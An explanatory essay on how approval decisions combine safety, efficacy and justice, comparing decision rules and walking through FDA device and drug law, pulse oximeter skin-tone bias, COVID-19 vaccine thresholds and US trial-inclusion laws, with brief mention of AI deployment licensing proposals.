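# Combining Safety, Efficacy and Justice in One Decision to Approve or Deploy

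## What it means to decide on three criteria at once

A public regulator usually decides whether to release a new drug or medical device. The decision to release a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, rests mostly with the company that built it. Whoever decides has reason to ask how much harm the product may do, whether it works, and whether its benefits and harms fall fairly on different groups of people. A product may be safe and highly effective but still serve one part of the population badly, so the decision-maker needs a way to combine the three answers into one decision. Device law, drug law and the policies of AI developers do this differently, but the same few terms can describe all of them.

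### Gates

A gate is a point where a product must stop until a named body decides, on stated criteria, whether it may continue. NASA divides the life of a large project into phases separated by "Key Decision Points", where a designated authority determines whether the project is ready for the next phase. The authority may let the project proceed, let it proceed with conditions that the team must meet by an agreed date, send it back for another attempt, or end it.

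A body deciding on a product can approve it, refuse it, approve it with restrictions, or ask for more evidence. When there are several criteria, a restriction can improve the product's score on one and lower its score on another. For example, if a device works badly in children, limiting it to adults removes a safety problem but leaves children without the device.

A body that never refuses anything is not operating a gate. *Decision Gate 9*, a University at Buffalo summary of research on product development, cites a survey of 105 business units. Some firms in the survey claimed to have gates, but these were mostly project reviews that rarely ended a project.

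### Safety, efficacy and justice

Safety is how likely and how severe a product's harms are. Efficacy is whether the product delivers its intended benefit. (Some laws say "effectiveness" instead, though that word often means performance in ordinary use rather than in a controlled trial.) Both are usually totals or averages over everyone who uses the product. Justice is whether benefits, harms and access are fairly spread across groups, which an average cannot show. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) made the general version of this point against classical utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement is the one with the largest sum of satisfaction. He argued that adding up gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person ignores that they belong to different people.

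In approval and deployment decisions, people use "justice" to mean at least three things: who took part in the testing, who benefits from or is harmed by the finished product, and who can get it. Suppose a company tests a heart drug on volunteers who mirror the country's patients in age, sex and ancestry. The testing is fair, but the trial may still find that the drug works half as well in one group. If the drug is also too expensive for public hospitals, the patients who would benefit most may never receive it. Conversely, a drug tested only on men may work just as well in women, but the trial provides no evidence that it does.

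Fair inclusion in testing is a procedural part of justice, and it is one of four principles for selecting research participants fairly in MacKay and Saylor's *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection*. It requires a mix of participants broad enough that the resulting knowledge fairly benefits members of society. Fair burden sharing applies to studies that are likely to leave participants worse off, and fair opportunity applies to studies that are likely to leave them better off. The fourth principle covers risks to bystanders, such as infection.

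These principles sometimes conflict with each other. Fair inclusion requires research on heart disease in low-income African American patients with several illnesses, but this research puts new burdens on people who already carry many. Recruiting extra members of an under-studied group can also mean turning away eager volunteers who would have benefited. MacKay and Saylor favor inclusion in the second conflict because, in their view, knowledge that serves everyone matters more than a place in one particular study, to which nobody has a right. So even the narrowest of the three meanings needs a rule for trade-offs among its own principles.

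Countries that help test a new drug often still lack access to it years after its approval. *Evaluation of Drug Trials in High-, Middle-, and Low-Income Countries* examined whether new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration reached the market in the countries that hosted their trials. Within one year of the American approval, 7 percent of the host countries had market access to the drugs they had helped to test. Within five years, 31 percent did. Access was lowest in Africa. A sponsor could have recruited a diverse set of participants and still have left most of the host countries without the drug.

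*Ethical clinical trial design and differences in treatment effects* adds that justice also requires a trial to give a valid answer for each local setting, even when the sponsor means to sell the therapy everywhere. Much of the literature uses one word for all of these concerns. *Equity and capacity to benefit from early access to medicines schemes*, for example, describes equity in research as running from diverse representation among participants to access after approval. Such a broad term is a reasonable way to describe what people care about, but it is awkward to use when deciding whether to approve or deploy something, because a low score on "justice" might call for more testing, a redesign or a lower price, and decision-makers can't tell which from the score alone.

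An assessment can also count the same fact twice. A device that injures one group more often than others loses marks on both safety and justice. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), an official guide for UK policymakers, recommends criteria with no causal link between them for this sort of reason. One remedy is to score safety as the average harm and justice as the gap between groups, though the two scores will still tend to correlate.

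### Ways of combining the criteria

Three hypothetical products each have a score from 0 to 10 on safety, efficacy and justice. Higher is better, so a 10 on safety means very little harm.

| Product | Safety | Efficacy | Justice | Floor of 6 on each criterion | Equal-weight total, cutoff 22 | Rank with safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 4 | Refuse | 22: approve | 2nd |
| Y | 7 | 7 | 7 | Approve | 21: refuse | 3rd |
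| Z | 10 | 5 | 8 | Refuse | 23: approve | 1st |

None of the three products is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on some, which would leave little to argue about. X beats Y on safety and efficacy but loses on justice. Z beats Y on safety and justice but loses on efficacy. X beats Z on efficacy but loses on justice. Choosing among them requires settling how a gain on one criterion compares with a loss on another, or whether such comparisons are allowed at all.

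A floor rule requires a minimum score on every criterion, so strength on one cannot make up for weakness on another. Marketing Dictionary's *choice criteria* lists it under its technical name, the conjunctive rule. With a floor of 6 on each criterion, X fails on justice and Z fails on efficacy. Only Y passes, although it does not have the highest score on any criterion.

Floors, or minimum scores, appeal to people who design approval rules for dangerous products. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for licensing high-risk AI systems, sets thresholds on five dimensions: risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of the confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the evidence) must also clear the threshold. This counts uncertainty against the applicant, so a product with a safety score of 7, give or take 2,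 would fail a floor of 6 because the lower end of its range is 5.

Different people may also set the minimums. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) describes AI releases that must satisfy safety reviewers, compliance staff and domain experts, each with their own minimum, and calls such a process "conservative by design". It also suggests a way to loosen the process. A company could send 90 percent of its traffic to a strong but risky model and 10 percent to a robust fallback, and the mixture might satisfy everyone's limit on total risk. In the table above, giving half the users X and half Z produces averages of 9.5, 7 and 6, which meet all three minimums although each product fails alone. Averaging may be acceptable for safety and efficacy, but it is doubtful for justice, since half the users still get the product that scored 4, and a great deal depends on who those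 users are.

A floor can be set without using a number. *Regulating international clinical research* proposes that policy-makers examine protections for research participants in three steps: weighing benefits against costs, looking at how both are distributed across groups, and asking whether anyone's rights are undermined. A problem at any step is a reason to revise the protections. Each step takes judgement, but benefits that outweigh costs do not excuse undermining someone's rights.

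A weighted rule multiplies each criterion's score by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a cutoff. The total is V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, where each v is a score, each w is a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The ratio between two weights sets how much of one criterion the rule treats as worth one unit of another. With equal weights, one more point of justice makes up for one less point of safety, and V is the average of the three scores. A cutoff of 22 out of 30 for the summed scores is then a cutoff of about 7.33 for V. X and Z clear it, and Y does not.

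Y would fail that cutoff under any weights, because a product that scores 7 on every criterion always averages 7. A lower cutoff could let Y through, but Y would beat both rivals only if safety counted for less than 16 percent of the total and justice for more than 40 percent, which few regulators would want to defend. Someone who approves only Y probably believes that two 9s cannot make up for a 4, rather than weighing the criteria in unusual proportions.

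Weighted rules depend on conditions that are easy to miss. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for UK civil servants, explains that simple addition is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria stays the same whatever the level of a third. If a participant answers "it depends" when asked about a trade-off, that is a warning sign that the condition fails. That answer seems quite likely here. If asked how much efficacy they would give up for a fairer product, many people would first want to know how dangerous it is.

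A criterion's weight should reflect how much the swing from its worst level to its best level matters, so the guide also rejects the common practice of asking people how "important" each criterion is and using the answers as weights. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters enormously to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice. Setting weights is harder at a gate, where there is often only one product and no rivals to mark the worst and best levels. Somebody must fix the ends of the scale in advance, and moving them changes what a given weight means.

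A priority rule settles one criterion first and looks at the next only when the first does not decide. Such a rule is called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters tie. Putting safety first ranks Z above X and X above Y. Efficacy and justice play no part, because no two products tie on safety. Rawls, who gave equal liberty this kind of priority over economic questions, recognized that later principles never come into play unless the earlier ones set definite requirements that an arrangement can fully meet. If "safety first" instead means that products must score at least 9 on safety and are then compared on efficacy, X and Z qualify and X wins, even though the order of the criteria is the same. The strict version also lets a one-point difference in safety, which might be only measurement error, override any difference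 in efficacy or justice. Rawls thought that a lexical order could not in general be strictly correct, though it might be a useful approximation in special conditions.

A committee can also use unstructured judgement, in which it reads the file, discusses it and decides. Rawls called the philosophical counterpart "intuitionism", a view with several basic principles and no explicit method for balancing them. He did not think it irrational, and allowed that it might be the best anyone can do. An observer could work out weights that would reproduce a committee's past decisions, but they would describe the committee's habits without justifying them. This hardly matters in practice while members agree, but when they disagree they have no basis for settling the dispute, and they tend to stress whichever consideration favours their own position. Such a committee could approve any of X, Y and Z and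 give a sincere explanation.

Real procedures often mix these rules. Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) describe shoppers who use minimum standards to discard most of a long list and then weigh up what remains. Similarly, under the UK guidance, officials first drop any option that misses a minimum standard and use weights only if there is no clear winner. *AI Deployment Authorisation* changes the rule with the stakes. It usually applies thresholds on every dimension, but it uses a priority order for national security systems and weighted totals for low-risk administrative ones.

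In the example, one rule approves only Y, another approves X and Z but not Y, and a third ranks Z first and Y last. These results differ without any disagreement about weights, so choosing a rule is itself a value judgement.

### When a weight is arbitrary

A weight is arbitrary if it decides the outcome although no stated reason favours it over other values that would reverse the outcome. Product X, for example, sits exactly on the cutoff, so a regulator would approve it with a justice weight of 33 percent and refuse it with a justice weight of 34 percent. If the regulator chose equal weights because equality looked neutral, and cannot say why 33 is better than 34, then the weight is arbitrary.

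Both halves of the definition are necessary. A weight chosen without a reason is harmless if every plausible alternative leads to the same decision, and disagreement alone does not make a reasoned weight arbitrary. A regulator might say that safety should count for more than efficacy because an injury can be permanent, while a patient who gets no benefit can often try something else. A patient with a fatal disease and no other treatment could reasonably object. Because the regulator has given a reason, the two can debate it, as people should be able to do with value judgements. Decancq and Lugo argue in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* that because weights express value judgements, whoever sets them should make them explicit enough for public scrutiny and respect the preferences of the people concerned.

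However, reasons tend to support a range of weights. The argument about permanent injury supports giving safety more weight than efficacy, but not choosing 45 percent over 40. If the decision changes within the supported range, the exact weight is still arbitrary for that decision.

In ordinary policy analysis, changing the weights given to criteria can change which option wins. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* works through an invented case with four criteria, weighted at 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent. Option A wins with 85 points to Option C's 78.5. Changing the weights to 20, 60, 10 and 10 percent puts C ahead, 83 to 82.5. The guide advises going back to the stakeholders to ask which trade-offs matter most to them, and perhaps taking both options forward. A planner drawing up a shortlist can do that, but it is harder for a body that must approve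 or refuse one product.

Economists have had the same dispute over indices that rank countries. Ravallion, in *Mashup Indices of Development*, criticises indices whose makers are essentially free to set the components because theory and practice offer little guidance. He argues that this often leaves the meaning and robustness of the rankings unclear. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, consider a practical response, which is to recalculate the comparison under other weights and see whether the result holds. They point out that earlier proposals gave too little guidance on which other weights to try. A sufficiently strange set of weights can overturn almost any comparison, and ruling out such weights also requires reasons.

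Using floors instead of weights still requires a reason for each number, because changing the floors changes which products are approved. Only Y passes with floors of 6, Y and Z pass with floors of 5, all three pass with floors of 4, and none passes with floors of 8. Rawls held that assigning weights is an essential part of any conception of justice, and that if nobody can explain the weights by reasonable ethical criteria, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end".

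Whether real gates can avoid that is partly a question of fact. The written rules for devices, drugs and AI models show how each field combines the criteria and where the rules leave room for judgement. Individual decisions in which the criteria conflicted show how officials and companies used that room. Hospitals and governments already screen AI systems, and their experience can show whether an organisation can apply all three criteria in one process. Trв statistics limit what anyone can know about small groups, and so how demanding a justice criterion can sensibly be. Formal theory can prove that no rule has every property people want, but it cannot settle which property to give up. Experiments and surveys can measure the rates at which people trade safety against efficacy or fairness. The resulting weights describe the people surveyed, and using them to justify a regulator's decision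 takes a further argument.

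## The written rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. It exempts most low-risk products from review before sale. A company with a product in the highest class, such as an implanted pacemaker, must apply for premarket approval and give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most devices in between go through a quicker review that compares them with an older product.

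### The legal test for approval

Under the federal statute (21 U.S.C. 360c), the FDA judges a device for the people it is intended for and under the conditions of use on its label. It must weigh any probable benefit to health against any probable risk of injury or illness. The implementing regulation, 21 CFR 860.7, requires two findings, which are quoted in the FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019). The first is reasonable assurance of safety, which exists when valid scientific evidence shows that probable benefits outweigh probable risks. The second is reasonable assurance of effectiveness, which exists when using the device as labelled will produce "clinically significant results" in "a significant portion of the target population".

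The legal meaning of "safe" therefore already includes a trade-off between risk and benefit. An implant whose surgery kills one patient in a hundred can be legally safe if it helps the others enough, and a device with only trivial side effects can fail to qualify as safe if it does nothing useful. The law sets no separate minimum for safety. The effectiveness requirement is closer to a minimum, because a device that gives nobody a clinically significant result cannot pass, however harmless it is.

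The regulation gives no percentage for "a significant portion" and sets no requirement about who makes up the rest. Suppose a device is meant for 1,000 patients, 850 with light skin and 150 with dark skin. It works for 90 percent of the light-skinned patients and 30 percent of the dark-skinned ones, or 810 people in all. A rival device works for 81 percent of each group, also 810 people. Both could meet the effectiveness standard, and its wording gives no reason to prefer the rival.

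Patients in the minority have some protection. If the device injures them, the FDA counts those injuries as risks when it weighs risks against benefits, and it can add a warning or restrict the label to patients who benefit. But a device that merely fails to help a small group adds little to the total risk, and a restricted label leaves that group without the product. The law lets the FDA consider unequal results but sets no limit on how unequal they can be.

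### The 2019 guidance and its worksheet

The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) describes how reviewers should weigh a device's benefits against its risks. It is guidance, so it does not bind companies or the agency. Reviewers consider the type, size and duration of the benefit, and the probability that a patient will experience it. They also consider the severity, number, rate, probability and duration of harmful events. For diagnostic tests, they consider the consequences of wrong results as well, since a false positive can lead to needless treatment and a false negative can delay needed treatment.

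Reviewers also ask how uncertain the evidence is, how serious the disease is, whether other treatments exist, and whether training or warnings could reduce the risk. They may consider what patients would accept, including evidence from patient preference studies. The FDA may tolerate more uncertainty about a new technology that addresses an unmet medical need, and it can require further studies after approval. It might therefore approve a device with a small, uncertain benefit when patients have no alternative, but reject the same device if a good alternative were already on the market.

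The FDA does not treat justice as a separate factor, but two of its instructions to reviewers bear on it. It tells them that benefits may vary across a population, and it has them consider, as part of assessing uncertainty, whether the people in the trial resemble the people who will use the device. A reviewer who follows these instructions could discover that a device works badly in one group, but the worksheet has no question about whether that difference is fair.

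The worksheet takes the reviewer through nine questions:

- Question 1 is whether there is any evidence of clinical benefit. If there is none, the reviewer cannot recommend approval for the proposed use.
- Questions 2 to 4 cover uncertainty about the benefits, whether the risks are more than minimal, and uncertainty about the risks. Every answer leads to the next question.
- Question 5 is whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A reviewer who can't yet conclude that they do asks again after considering the additional factors (question 6), ways of reducing the risks (question 7) and studies after approval (question 8).
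- Question 9 is whether there is evidence of benefit for a modified use. If so, the reviewer starts again with that use, and if not, the recommendation is to refuse.

So the procedure sets a low minimum standard at question 1 and relies on unstructured judgement after that. The reviewer rates uncertainty as low, medium or high, but no formula converts a "high" rating into a lower score or a required amount of extra benefit. The FDA says the proper weighting can change as new treatments appear, yet it assigns no numerical weight to any factor.

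One of the guidance's hypothetical examples shows what is missing. A blood test is intended for women aged 40 or over whose mammogram is rated BI-RADS 4, a category for which doctors normally recommend a biopsy. A woman whose blood test is negative could instead wait a few months for further tests. All 400 women in the example's study also had a biopsy, which showed whether they had cancer.

| Blood test result | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
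|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: biopsy now | 97 | 75 | 172 |
| Negative: wait | 3 | 225 | 228 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The test would spare 225 women without cancer an immediate biopsy and delay the diagnosis of 3 women with cancer, or 75 biopsies avoided for each delayed diagnosis. Suppose one delayed diagnosis is as bad as *w* unnecessary biopsies. The net benefit, counted in biopsies, is then 225 − 3*w*, which is positive only if *w* is below 75. The FDA notes that the 75-to-1 figure is "not weighted" for the different clinical impacts of a biopsy and a missed cancer, and does not give a value for *w*.

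The hypothetical company defends the risk by pointing to existing practice. Doctors already tell most women in the less suspicious category, BI-RADS 3, to wait, although about 2 percent of them have cancer. That practice accepts one delayed diagnosis for about every 49 biopsies avoided. Only 1.3 percent of the women who tested negative had cancer, so the new test avoids more biopsies per delayed diagnosis. It is sensible to take the weight given to a delayed diagnosis from a tradeoff that doctors and patients already accept. The FDA objects that a cancer missed in a BI-RADS 4 patient may do more damage than one missed in a BI-RADS 3 patient, so this weight may be too low.

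Sampling error makes the comparison even less precise. The study's 95 percent confidence intervals allow for the test missing from 1 to about 8 or 9 of every 100 cancers. The break-even value of *w* falls from 75 to about 25 at the pessimistic ends of the intervals for missed cancers and avoided biopsies, and rises to about 239 at the optimistic ends. The FDA says it might find the device not approvable, but would probably first consult an advisory panel, which would have to supply the missing judgement.

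Benefit and harm are easier to weigh when they are measured in the same unit. In a simplified account of a real decision, the FDA describes an implanted heart monitor that saved patients about three days in hospital but required a two-day stay to implant. The net gain was about one day, and similar devices gave a similar benefit without surgery. The agency refused approval because one day did not justify the risk of surgical complications. It still had to weigh a day in hospital against a complication, but hardly anyone would weigh them differently enough to reverse the decision.

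### Clearance by comparison with an older device

Most devices that the FDA reviews, including most AI devices, enter the market through 510(k) clearance, which does not involve this full weighing. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Broadly, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must leave it at least as safe and effective without raising new kinds of safety questions. The FDA says manufacturers can often show this without clinical tests.

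The comparison limits marginal risk, the risk that a new product adds to what similar products already impose. It can also preserve an old flaw. If a predicate works badly in one group, a new device that works equally badly in that group is equivalent in that respect, and it can then serve as the predicate for a later device. An AI program for reading scans could inherit an accepted level of unequal performance this way, unless the FDA asked for results by group.

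### The pulse oximeter

Pulse oximeters are a familiar example. They shine light through a finger or another part of the body to estimate the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. This is much quicker than drawing blood from an artery, but skin pigment also absorbs light and can distort the estimate. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises a commentary by Lipnick and colleagues, who note that the first reports of problems in people with darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago.

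*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), by Sjoding and colleagues, brought the problem to wide attention. The study matched oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken at almost the same time, using records from patients on supplemental oxygen at the University of Michigan and from intensive care patients at 178 other hospitals. At Michigan, when the oximeter gave a fairly reassuring reading of 92 to 96 percent, the blood test showed a true oxygen level below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of measurements from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from white patients. In the other hospitals, the rates were 17.0 and 6.2 percent.

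The researchers used recorded race, which is an imperfect guide to skin pigment, and sick patients differ in other ways that affect readings, such as blood flow to the fingers. Even so, the disparity was about threefold in two separate sets of patients. Even in the worse set of figures, 83 percent of the reassuring readings from Black patients did not conceal an oxygen level below 88 percent. An oximeter could therefore arguably meet the standard of "a significant portion of the target population" among Black patients alone and still put them at nearly three times the risk of a dangerous error.

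In 2013, the FDA had already recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on at least ten people with varied skin colour, including at least two with dark skin, or 15 percent if that was more. Two people are too few to measure a difference reliably, and many companies did not report even that much. In an analysis led by Johns Hopkins researchers and described in Sleep Review, only 25 percent of FDA clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 search terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1 percent before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have done the tests without mentioning them in the summary, but a hospital choosing an oximeter could not have known.

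### A numerical limit on unequal error

In January 2025 the FDA published a much more demanding draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). It recommends a laboratory study in which researchers lower the oxygen levels of at least 150 healthy adults under controlled conditions. The study should produce at least 3,000 oximeter readings, each paired with an arterial blood result, covering true oxygen levels from 70 to 100 percent.

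Researchers would measure skin tone in two ways. They would compare each participant's forehead with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten colours, and sort people into groups at levels 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Each group must contain at least a quarter of the participants. They would also use a colour meter to calculate the individual typology angle (ITA), a continuous measure that is lower for darker skin:

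ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Here L* is the lightness of the skin and b* is its position on a scale from blue to yellow. The lightest colour on the Monk chart has an angle of about 83 degrees and the darkest about −84. At least half of the people in the darkest group must have an angle of −50 degrees or lower, which stops a company from filling the group with people whose skin is only just dark enough to qualify.

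The oximeter then has to meet three criteria:

| What the study measures | True oxygen of 70–85% | True oxygen above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error over all participants | below 3 points | below 3 points |
| Largest difference in average error between Monk groups | below 3.5 points | below 1.5 points |
| Difference in average error across 100 degrees of ITA | below 3.5 points | below 1.5 points |

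The typical error is a root mean square. Researchers square every error across the whole range of oxygen levels, average all the squares together and take the square root. The whole 95 percent confidence interval must lie within each limit, so a measured difference of 1.4 points would usually fail the 1.5-point limit.

This is a floor rule that includes justice, so nobody has to decide how much accuracy to trade for fairness. The limits of 1.5 and 3.5 are still a choice, and the part of the draft that sets them gives no reason for choosing them over, say, 1 and 3. A looser limit at low oxygen levels has a practical justification, since oximeters are generally less accurate there, but it allows the largest inequality in the sickest patients. The FDA expects that some oximeters already on sale may meet the criteria, which would make the limits achievable but would not show that they are low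 enough to protect patients.

A small difference in average error can cause a large difference in missed cases. Suppose an oximeter's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and average zero on light skin and 1 point too high on dark skin. To show 92 or more for a patient whose true level is 87, the device must read at least 5 points too high. That would happen about 2.3 percent of the time on light skin and 5.5 percent on dark skin. The device could satisfy all three criteria and still miss dangerous oxygen levels more than twice as often in dark-skinned patients.

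A limit on the difference can also fail a better device and pass a worse one. An oximeter that has no average error on light skin but reads 2 points too high on dark skin at normal oxygen levels would fail. A second oximeter that reads 1 point too high on light skin and 2 points too high on dark skin has a difference of only 1 point, so it can pass if its overall error stays below 3, although it is worse for light-skinned patients and no better for anyone else. A direct limit on the error in the worst-served group would avoid this. The draft's limit on overall error only partly prevents it, because that error is averaged over all patients.

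In the draft, the FDA also does not say that it would refuse every oximeter that misses the limits. A manufacturer that meets the criteria may state on the package that the device performs comparably across skin tones, and the FDA intends to list such devices on its website. The agency recommends that makers of oximeters already on the market collect the same kind of evidence, but they can keep selling them in the meantime. The draft does not cover oximeters sold for "general wellness", which include many of those in pharmacies and online shops, according to Healthcare Dive. Lipnick and colleagues called the draft a great step forward but warned that it could have unintended negative consequences unless it was refined.

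By late 2026 the pulse oximeter guidance was still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a work plan from the agency's device centre, listed pulse oximeters only among documents "under construction". In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing the guidance was a second-tier priority for the following year, which means the FDA will publish it if resources permit. Until then, the 2013 recommendations remain in place.

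Researchers continue to find effects beyond the oxygen reading. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) covers a study of sleep tests, in which doctors often use an oximeter to judge how severe a patient's sleep apnoea is. When compared with events defined by airflow, scoring based on oxygen levels picked up roughly 20 percent fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones. An oximeter's error can therefore affect a diagnosis made with a different device, and a limit written for the oximeter does not limit inequality in that diagnosis.

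### The British review

The British government commissioned a broader inquiry, *Equity in Medical Devices: Independent Review* (2024), led by the public health researcher Margaret Whitehead. Her panel examined optical devices such as oximeters, AI-assisted devices, and scores that predict disease from many genes. It found that oximeters can overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin. It had evidence from American hospitals of resulting harm, but found no studies of whether the problem had affected care in the National Health Service (NHS). The panel still recommended safer use of existing oximeters and stronger standards for approving new ones.

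The government accepted the case for action in March 2024. The NHS updated its advice on the limits of oximeters, and the British device regulator began asking companies to describe in their applications how they would address bias. This approach covers far more products than the American draft, including AI devices for which nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent of the 1.5-point limit. It also leaves more to judgement, since a company can describe a sensible plan for addressing bias and still produce a device with a large difference in error.

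## The written rules for drugs and for who is enrolled in trials

American drug law, like device law, requires a product to be safe and effective. It does not explicitly tell the FDA to weigh benefit against risk, so the agency has had to add that step itself. Congress has also passed laws about who takes part in trials, and these are closer to a written rule on justice than anything in the approval test.

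### Safety and substantial evidence

The drug statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, lists the grounds for refusing a drug. The FDA must refuse if the company has not adequately tested the drug's safety, if the results do not show that the drug is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. It must also refuse if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. The other grounds concern manufacturing, patent information and misleading labels. If none applies, the FDA must approve the drug.

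In 1962 Congress began requiring substantial evidence that a drug is effective. Such evidence means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works as claimed. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to accept one such trial if other evidence confirms it.

The statute sets a minimum for the quality of the evidence but not for the size of the effect. A pill that lowers blood pressure only slightly could meet the effectiveness requirement if the trial was large enough to show that the change was real. The statute also doesn't say how much risk a "safe" drug can have. Nearly every drug that works has side effects, so the FDA treats a drug as safe, as it does a device, when its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients described on the label. Neither the safety requirement nor the effectiveness requirement covers how benefits are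 distributed across groups.

### The benefit-risk framework

In 2012 Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured framework for assessing benefits and risks. The FDA's version is a table with four rows. Reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another.

| Row | What reviewers discuss |
|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How serious the disease is and whom it affects |
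| Current treatment options | What patients can already take, and how well it works |
| Benefit | What the trials showed, and how much it matters to patients |
| Risk and risk management | The harms, and whether warnings or other measures can reduce them |

Reviewers finish with an overall conclusion in prose. Like the device worksheet, the framework has no scores or weights. Two reviewers could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about approval, because one considers a serious bleed worse relative to a stroke than the other does. The framework would make it easier to see where they disagree but would not settle the dispute.

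Congress created the framework in one sentence and provided in the next that it does not alter the criteria for approval. The framework has no row for justice, although a reviewer can note under benefit or risk that, for instance, the trial had few older patients, and treat that as uncertainty.

### The COVID-19 vaccine thresholds

The FDA did publish a numerical gate in June 2020. Vaccines come under a separate licensing statute, but they too must be safe and effective, and the FDA's *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) told manufacturers how effective. Vaccine efficacy is the proportion by which a vaccine reduces the rate of disease compared with a placebo:

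efficacy = 1 − (rate of disease in the vaccine group / rate of disease in the placebo group)

The FDA asked for a COVID-19 vaccine's estimated efficacy to be at least 50 percent, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30 percent. Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size, with 102 cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group and 51 in the vaccine group. The estimate is 50 percent and the 95 percent interval starts just above 30 percent, so the vaccine barely passes. With 50 and 25 cases, the estimate is the same, but the interval starts at about 19 percent and the vaccine fails. The second condition stops a manufacturer from relying on a lucky result in a small trial.

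Emergency authorisation lets people use a product before it has a full licence. In the presentation *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, Fink (2020) told the FDA's outside advisers that the two routes had the same efficacy thresholds and differed mainly in how long researchers had to follow participants.

| | Full licence | Emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|
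| Efficacy estimate | At least 50% | At least 50% |
| Lower end of the interval | Above 30% | Above 30% |
| Safety follow-up | At least 6 months for serious adverse events | Median of 2 months after the full course |
| People vaccinated | At least 3,000 | Well over 3,000, followed for at least 1 month |

Fink's reason for the two-month median was that rare immune reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so researchers would have time to see them. That is a fairly good reason to reject one month, but not a particular reason to prefer two months to three.

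The case for the efficacy threshold was less specific. According to Fink, a weak vaccine could do more harm than good by making people less careful and interfering with trials of better vaccines. It could also become the standard against which later vaccines were tested. Under the 2020 guidance, a company could compare a new vaccine with a proven one instead of a placebo, and the results had to rule out more than 10 percent extra disease. If the first vaccine had an efficacy of 50 percent and each of three successors allowed 10 percent more disease than the one before, the last would be only about 33 percent effective. These are good reasons for a demanding threshold, but they support 45 or 60 percent about as well as 50. A vaccine with an estimated efficacy of 48 percent would therefore have failed even though the argument does not show that 50 percent is the right cutoff.

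The FDA was much vaguer about who should be in the trials. It "strongly" encouraged manufacturers to enrol the populations most affected by COVID-19, specifically racial and ethnic minorities, but gave no number. Fink's presentation called for "adequate numbers" of them. The agency was a little more definite about age, expecting enough vaccinated participants to judge safety separately in younger adults and in elderly people. All of this was non-binding guidance, including the 50 percent efficacy figure. But a manufacturer could use the guidance to tell in advance whether 48 percent efficacy would be enough, though not whether 6 percent Black participants would be.

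The efficacy threshold did not fill the gap, because it applied to the average across all participants. In the trial that barely passed, suppose 15 of the 102 placebo cases were in a minority group and 87 were in the majority. If the vaccine did nothing for the minority, there would be about 15 cases among its vaccinated members too. The vaccine would still pass the threshold, with 50 percent efficacy overall, if it cut the majority's cases from 87 to 36. Reviewers looking at the results by group would probably notice the difference, but with so few cases they could not be sure it was real.

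Safety can also require leaving some people out of trials, at least at first. The FDA advised COVID-19 vaccine manufacturers to begin with healthy adults at low risk of severe disease, because some earlier vaccines had made later infections worse. Manufacturers could enrol people at higher risk once there was some evidence of safety. This is a priority rule within the testing programme that puts safety before inclusion.

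### The inclusion laws of 1993 and 2022

Congress first made inclusion a legal duty in the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993. The Act requires the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, to ensure that the clinical research it conducts or funds includes women and members of minority groups. The NIH cannot accept cost as a reason for leaving them out of a clinical trial. The trial's design must also allow "a valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects these groups differently.

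That last duty goes beyond enrolment, but NIH policy interprets a valid analysis as simply an unbiased one. Unless earlier evidence points to a difference between groups, the trial does not have to be large enough to detect one reliably. The treatment also doesn't have to work equally well in every group. The Act does not apply to a company that pays for its own trials, as companies developing new drugs usually do.

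For those companies, Congress relied on advice, telling the health secretary in 1997 to develop guidance, "as appropriate", on including women and minorities in drug trials. It passed a firmer law, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, in December 2022. Section 3601 requires a company to give the FDA a diversity action plan for each phase 3 trial (a large trial that normally comes just before an application for approval) and for other pivotal studies. It also covers many device studies.

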